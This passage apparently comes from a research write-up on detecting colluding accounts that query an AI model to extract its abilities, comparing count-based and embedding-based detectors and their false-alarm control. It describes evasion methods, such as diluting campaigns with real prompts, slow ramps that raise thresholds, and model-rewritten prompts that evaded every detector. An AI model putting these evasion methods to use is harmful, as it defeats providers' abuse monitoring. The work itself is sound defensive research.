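- A plain dataset campaign sends problems from MetaMathQA, a public collection of generated maths questions.
- A diluted campaign replaces half of those problems with prompts that real users wrote.
- The least detectable campaign consists entirely of real users' prompts, half of them about maths. In ordinary traffic the share is 1.48%.

A detection counts only if the detector raises an alarm in the week with the campaign and stays silent in the same week without it. Khilar wrote down predictions before each run, 184 in all. Of these, 75 held, 30 held in part, 74 failed and 5 could not be tested. No outside body time-stamped the predictions, so readers have to trust Khilar that they were written before the runs.

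### Counting queries by topic

Two of the baselines in the study are count tests. The first measures the share of traffic from the busiest accounts, which colluders with ordinary volumes barely change. It also flagged 14.2% of ordinary development weeks, with a threshold meant to allow false alarms in only 1%.

The second, the volume scan, sorts queries into groups with similar meanings, counts the queries in each group and compares the counts with those from recent weeks. It is a scan statistic that searches over topics instead of time windows. The provider needs software to process the prompt text, but the test itself uses only the number of queries in each group.

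On the 17 untouched weeks, the volume scan caught 61% of the plain dataset campaigns, 37% of the diluted ones and 10% of the least detectable ones. It raised false alarms in 1.5% of cases.

Under the Poisson model, a count scan would easily detect the first two kinds of campaign. Suppose the monitored accounts send 5,000 queries in a week, of which 1.48%, or 74, concern maths. A plain campaign adds 1,640 more. If these all fall into one group, the score is about 3,700 nats, compared with a threshold of about 15 for a Poisson scan. A diluted campaign scores about 1,400 nats.

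The real scan missed 39% and 63% of them, probably because topics in ordinary traffic also surge. Some WildChat addresses send templated prompts in bulk, and a threshold taken from past weeks has to exceed most such surges. The campaign's queries may also have been spread over several groups, which lowers the score in each.

The results depended heavily on the set-up. The figures above use thresholds from the eight preceding weeks. When Khilar set the threshold from the whole history, false alarms stayed under control but the scan caught only 3% of dataset campaigns. Sorting the queries with a different language model cut detection of the diluted campaigns to 9% and raised false alarms to 6.2% of ordinary weeks. When the scan covered each week's whole population, 260 to 469 accounts, it caught 84% of the plain campaigns and 51% of the diluted ones, but false alarms rose to 11.3%.

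### Comparing what accounts ask about

The other detectors compare accounts by content. A language model converts each query into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for queries with similar meanings. We can picture each account as an arrow from the average of the previous four weeks' traffic towards the subjects the account asks about, with a long arrow meaning that the account is unusual.

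The two-scale test searches for a group of accounts whose arrows are long and point the same way. It then scores the group by comparing how tightly its queries cluster around a broad subject with how tightly they cluster as near-copies of one another.

When colluders dilute a campaign with ordinary prompts, all their arrows get shorter, so individual users with one strong interest stand out more than the campaign does. The colluders' arrows still point the same way, so a second detector, hollowed selection, gives all arrows the same length and looks only for accounts that share a direction. A third, multi-outlier selection, scores up to 20 such groups and keeps the highest score.

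The table shows the results for the untouched weeks, with thresholds meant to allow 1% false alarms.

| Detector | False alarms | Plain dataset | Diluted | Least detectable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volume scan | 1.5% | 61% | 37% | 10% |
| Two-scale test | 1.8% | 86% | 0% | 0% |
| Hollowed selection | 1.9% | 100% | 57% | 4% |
| Multi-outlier selection | 1.9% | 97% | 0% | 0% |

Hollowed selection was the best of the four detectors overall, but the volume scan came second on diluted campaigns, ahead of two more elaborate detectors. Multi-outlier selection caught no diluted campaigns because taking the maximum over 20 groups raises the threshold, just as scanning many time windows does. The volume scan's 10% detection rate on the least detectable campaigns may be due to chance. A rate measured over 17 weeks has a standard error of several percentage points, and four development runs of one test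 gave detection rates from 79% to 93%.

Khilar ran single-account tests only on the development weeks. They caught at most 1% of the campaigns and flagged 5.3% of ordinary weeks. Higher criticism, which counts slightly unusual accounts, caught no more campaigns and flagged 7.5% of ordinary weeks.

### Why whole past weeks must set the threshold

Setting a threshold for any of these tests requires knowing how high its scores go in ordinary traffic. Khilar first set the thresholds once, using early weeks. At a nominal false-alarm rate of 1%, the tests flagged 12% of later ordinary weeks, because users' interests drifted and later weeks contained more extreme individual users.

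Building artificial ordinary weeks by drawing accounts at random from past traffic is a common shortcut, but it causes false alarms because it separates people who act together. If thirty students work on the same homework in one week, random drawing scatters them over many artificial weeks, none of which contains a group as closely matched as the real one. In a simulation with such groups, thresholds set from randomly drawn accounts gave false alarms in 31% of cases for one test and in every case for another. Thresholds set from whole past windows, which keep the groups intact, gave false alarms in 0.6% of cases.

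Khilar therefore compares each week's score with the scores of whole past weeks. The simplest version is a conformal threshold, which for a 1% false-alarm rate is the score that only 1% of past windows exceeded. It doesn't require a model of the traffic, but it assumes that an ordinary new week is as likely as any past week to have a high score. The detectors still raised up to twice as many false alarms as planned on the untouched weeks.

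The whole-week approach also reduces the amount of data. Khilar drew 40 windows from each of the 24 development weeks, and hollowed selection raised no false alarm in any of the 960. If the windows were independent, the true false-alarm rate would be below about 0.3%. But windows from one week share the same users and events, so the 24 weeks without an alarm only support an upper bound of about 12%.

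### The barrier set by ordinary groups

Students with a shared deadline resemble a campaign in the results of any detector that searches for accounts acting together. Khilar defines the resulting limit, the benign-coordination barrier, as the score that the most distinctive group of ordinary users exceeds in only 1% of weeks. A detector that flags the highest-scoring group catches a campaign exactly when the campaign's score is above the barrier.

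The barrier depends only on ordinary traffic, so a provider can measure it before any campaign begins. In a separate simulation of attacks on an image classifier, Khilar added groups of ten honest accounts that sent half their queries to one narrow subject. These groups scored 83 to 159 on a measure of concentration, while the attacks scored 26 to 30. With 100 accounts, a single such group per window reduced detection from 100% to zero.

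How strongly accounts move together also changes over time. Khilar measured this and compared it with data in which the queries had been shuffled between accounts. The ratio was 1.14 in the development weeks, barely more than chance, and 2.22 in the untouched weeks.

If a campaign behaves exactly like some group of ordinary users, there is a hard limit on detection. Suppose such a group turns up in a fraction π of ordinary weeks, independently of everything else that week. Then no test with a false-alarm rate of α can detect the campaign with a probability above

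α / π

Khilar calls this law matching, because the campaign's queries follow the same probability law as the group's. A week with the campaign is indistinguishable from an ordinary week with the group, so the test detects the campaign only as often as it raises false alarms in the group's weeks. With α = 1% and a matching group in one week out of twenty, that is at most 20%, reached if all the false alarms fall in the group's weeks. If the group appears every week, detection can't exceed 1%.

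The limit applies to every test on the content or number of queries, but only when the match is exact. A relay comes closest to an exact match, though it may still differ if it mixes many people's sessions in one account. Khilar did not simulate a relay.

### A small difference buys the defender time

Most campaigns differ a little from ordinary groups. Khilar applies the rule from Wald's theory, used earlier for query counts, to these campaigns. The best possible test on weekly scores needs about ln(1/α)/D weeks on average, where D is the relative entropy per week between scores with and without the campaign. A sender who imitates ordinary users more closely reduces D and delays detection, but doesn't prevent it. The formula assumes that the campaign continues and that weeks are independent.

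At the measured rates, a provider that records only whether hollowed selection raised an alarm each week gets about 1.6 nats a week from a diluted campaign and needs about three weeks to confirm it at α = 1%. The least detectable campaign yields less than 0.03 nats a week and takes at least three years to confirm. The scores carry more information than the alarms. Hollowed selection ranked windows with the least detectable campaign above ordinary ones 97% of the time, so a test that adds up the scores might be much faster, though Khilar has not yet tried one.

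Khilar uses a conformal test martingale to add up evidence without knowing the distribution of ordinary scores. Each week, the provider finds the conformal p-value, roughly the share of past scores at least as high as the new one. If nothing has changed, p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. *Retrain or not retrain* (2021), by Vladimir Vovk and colleagues, describes the method as gambling against this even spread.

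The betting resembles that of the e-detector, except that the bettor stakes 1 at the start and adds nothing later. Each week the stake grows or shrinks by a factor that is large for small p-values but averages 1 if the p-values are evenly spread. The stake is then a martingale, or fair game. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that such a stake generally stays small when nothing has changed, so a large stake is evidence of a change. If nothing has changed, the chance that the stake ever reaches 100 is at most 1%, however many weeks the provider watches. The e-detector controls only the average time to a false alarm.

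*Betting on Moments* (2026) points out that the method works because it uses only the p-values and discards the rest of the data. A bettor who used the full data under the same assumptions could never win anything.

The guarantee slows detection. With 320 past windows, the smallest possible p-value is 1/321, and at that value Khilar's betting rule multiplies the stake by 9.4. Two such weeks bring the stake to 89, so it takes three weeks to reach 100 even for the most blatant campaign. A simple weekly alarm with a 1% threshold usually caught a dataset campaign in the first week, but on the untouched weeks it raised a false alarm within 16 weeks in about a quarter of the runs without a campaign.

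The stake also shrinks in quiet periods, so when a campaign follows a calm year, the stake has to recover those losses before it can approach 100. A CUSUM avoids this by resetting to zero.

### A slow ramp corrupts the history

To measure how much a gradual increase in abuse can distort a threshold, Khilar simulated campaigns that grew steadily through the eight calibration weeks. On the development weeks, the two-scale test caught 12% of these campaigns at full volume, compared with 95% of sudden ones. On the untouched weeks, detection fell from 98% to 32% for hollowed selection, from 80% to 2% for the two-scale test with conformal thresholds, and from 89% to zero for multi-outlier selection.

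The ramp raises the threshold even when the history is long. At 40 windows a week, 31 weeks of history contain 1,240 windows, and a 1% threshold lies just below the twelve highest scores. Eight weeks of ramp contribute 320 windows, so the highest-scoring ramp windows set the threshold.

On the development weeks, keeping a frozen copy of early weeks restored the two-scale test's detection rate to 44%, with 5.2% false alarms. Khilar calls the ramp the most serious threat to every detector in the study. The volume scan was not part of this test, but it is probably vulnerable too because it takes its threshold from the same eight weeks.

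In one proposed test, which doesn't depend on history, the provider slows down a flagged group of accounts at random times and checks whether the work moves to other accounts. Because the times are random, ordinary traffic can line up with them only by chance. In simulations, the test caught every campaign that reassigned its work, provided some of the colluders were outside the flagged group. It also gave a positive result for an honest team with automatic failover in 82% to 98% of runs. Running twelve weekly trials also takes a quarter of a year.

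### Evaluation runs and small shares

Companies often test a model by sending it a standard set of questions. Khilar simulated honest customers sending GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from ten accounts. On the untouched weeks, the two-scale test flagged these customers 87% of the time, hollowed selection flagged them every time, and the volume scan flagged them 46% of the time. MMLU, a test covering many subjects, triggered the two-scale test in only 2% to 7% of the development weeks.

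Khilar designed the two-scale test to detect machine-generated datasets, which contain few near-copies. But it detected 94% of the campaigns made of human-written questions and 79% of those made of generated questions. The detectors therefore flag groups of accounts that concentrate on an unusual subject, whatever their purpose.

The study also found no detector that was both powerful and reliably controlled false alarms at realistic shares of colluders, 2.5% or below. When Khilar kept the campaign at 50 accounts and enlarged the population from 250 to 10,000, the two-scale test's detection rate fell from 100% to zero. The campaign still scored above the threshold, but the search picked the wrong accounts. Multi-outlier selection found the campaign, but only with thresholds set in hindsight.

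The volume scan would also have trouble at this scale. If 100,000 accounts each sent 33 queries a week, about 49,000 of those queries would concern maths, and a plain campaign would raise that count by 3.4%. Under the Poisson model, this increase scores about 27 nats, enough for an alarm. But the school calendar alone probably changes the number of maths queries by more than that.

When the two-scale test raised an alarm, 94% to 100% of the accounts it flagged were colluders, but it flagged only 12% to 31% of the colluders. *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) uses timing to find the rest. If eight programs share 40 accounts and each waits for an answer before sending its next request, at most eight accounts are busy at once. The combined activity of the 40 accounts then varies less than that of 40 independent users, the opposite of overdispersion.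 Given a fifth of a campaign's accounts, the method ranked the remaining ones well above ordinary accounts within 20 minutes for several kinds of software. An honest company that splits its work among several accounts also produces this pattern.

### What undetected campaigns kept

Evading a detector helps a collector little if the answers don't improve the student model. Khilar trained a small model, SmolLM2-360M, on the questions and answers that each campaign would have collected. The model solved only 3.5% of GSM8K problems before training. Its score rose by 10.4 percentage points after 3,000 dataset queries and by 7.6 after 3,000 diluted ones. The ordinary prompts didn't improve its maths, so a diluted campaign raised its score about as much as a plain one half the size.

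The least detectable campaign added 2.2 points. Khilar also had a model rewrite maths problems in the style of real users' messages. Few of the rewrites passed as genuine, but when Khilar matched them as closely as possible to real prompts, the resulting campaign evaded every detector and added 4.4 points. This was the largest gain from any undetected campaign and 42% of the gain from the dataset campaign.

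That ceiling comes from one small student model, one benchmark and two training runs. The undetected campaigns improved the student by 4 to 18 problems out of 400, and the answers came from datasets and old logs, not from a live model. A frontier model might also write far more convincing imitations than the small model Khilar used.

Diluting the prompts does not reduce the gain from training when the student model already has the skill. Another small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, gained 9.8 points from only 100 maths prompts and no more from 900, and diluting them made no difference. It seems to have learned mainly the format of the answers. A company whose model is already strong may be in this position for some subjects, and would then need few queries and lose little by hiding them. The shortage of convincing prompts doesn't affect a relay either, because its customers supply them.

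### An easier test, and the older per-account approach

The detector that Liu and colleagues published in June 2026 appears to perform much better. It caught 59% of batches at a 5% attacker share, 93.7% at 10%, and all of them at 25% or more, and it raised false alarms on 0.3% of legitimate batches. Its score, the maximum mean discrepancy, compares how similar queries are within each of two batches with how similar they are between the batches.

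Liu and colleagues set the threshold on four-fifths of their legitimate queries and tested it on the rest, but both parts came from the same datasets, and the researchers drew every legitimate batch at random. The test therefore had no drift from week to week, and no group of users acting together could make one batch stand out. Drift and coordinated use had caused Khilar's first thresholds to fail. The attackers' queries also came from different sources than the legitimate ones; for example, the attackers' questions used a fixed template, while legitimate questions of the same kind did not.

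Khilar ran the same kind of test on real development weeks. With a nominal false-alarm rate of 1%, it flagged 11.6% of ordinary weeks and caught 60% of dataset campaigns, although the colluders were at least 14% of the accounts. This suggests that the other study's low false-alarm rate depended on its random batches and would not carry over to a provider's traffic.

Even the 0.3% rate is partly a result of the procedure. Liu and colleagues set the threshold at the level that 5% of comparisons between two legitimate batches exceed, but they score a new batch by averaging 20 comparisons, and that average fluctuates less than a single comparison does. With a single comparison, the rate was 5.3%.

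Batch size matters as much for content detectors as it does for counts. When attackers' queries made up 5% of a batch, detection on five of the fourteen pairs of attack and legitimate data fell from 74.4% with batches of 1,500 queries to 1.2% with batches of 100. When attackers' queries made up 5% of the reference data, 62.7% of clean batches set off the alarm, because ordinary traffic no longer resembled the reference.

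Earlier work mostly monitored one account at a time. *Model Extraction Warning in MLaaS Paradigm* (2017) was an exception. It estimated how much of a model its users, including those who colluded, could already have reconstructed from the answers. The best-known per-account method is PRADA (Juuti and colleagues, 2019), which measures how far each new query in an account's stream lies from the nearest earlier one. For ordinary users these distances roughly follow a normal distribution, and PRADA raises an alarm when they no longer fit one. In the original tests on image classifiers, it caught every attack with almost no false alarms.

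*A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) finds that methods like PRADA work well against large numbers of structured queries but may fail against attackers who imitate ordinary ones. In the comparison by Liu and colleagues, PRADA's original procedure did no better than chance even without such attackers, flagging 51.6% of ordinary users' query streams and 49.0% of attackers'. After they adapted it to batches and set its threshold from legitimate traffic, the false alarm rate fell to 7.3%, but it caught only 18.9% of batches with a 5% attacker share and 77.8% of those that came entirely from attackers.
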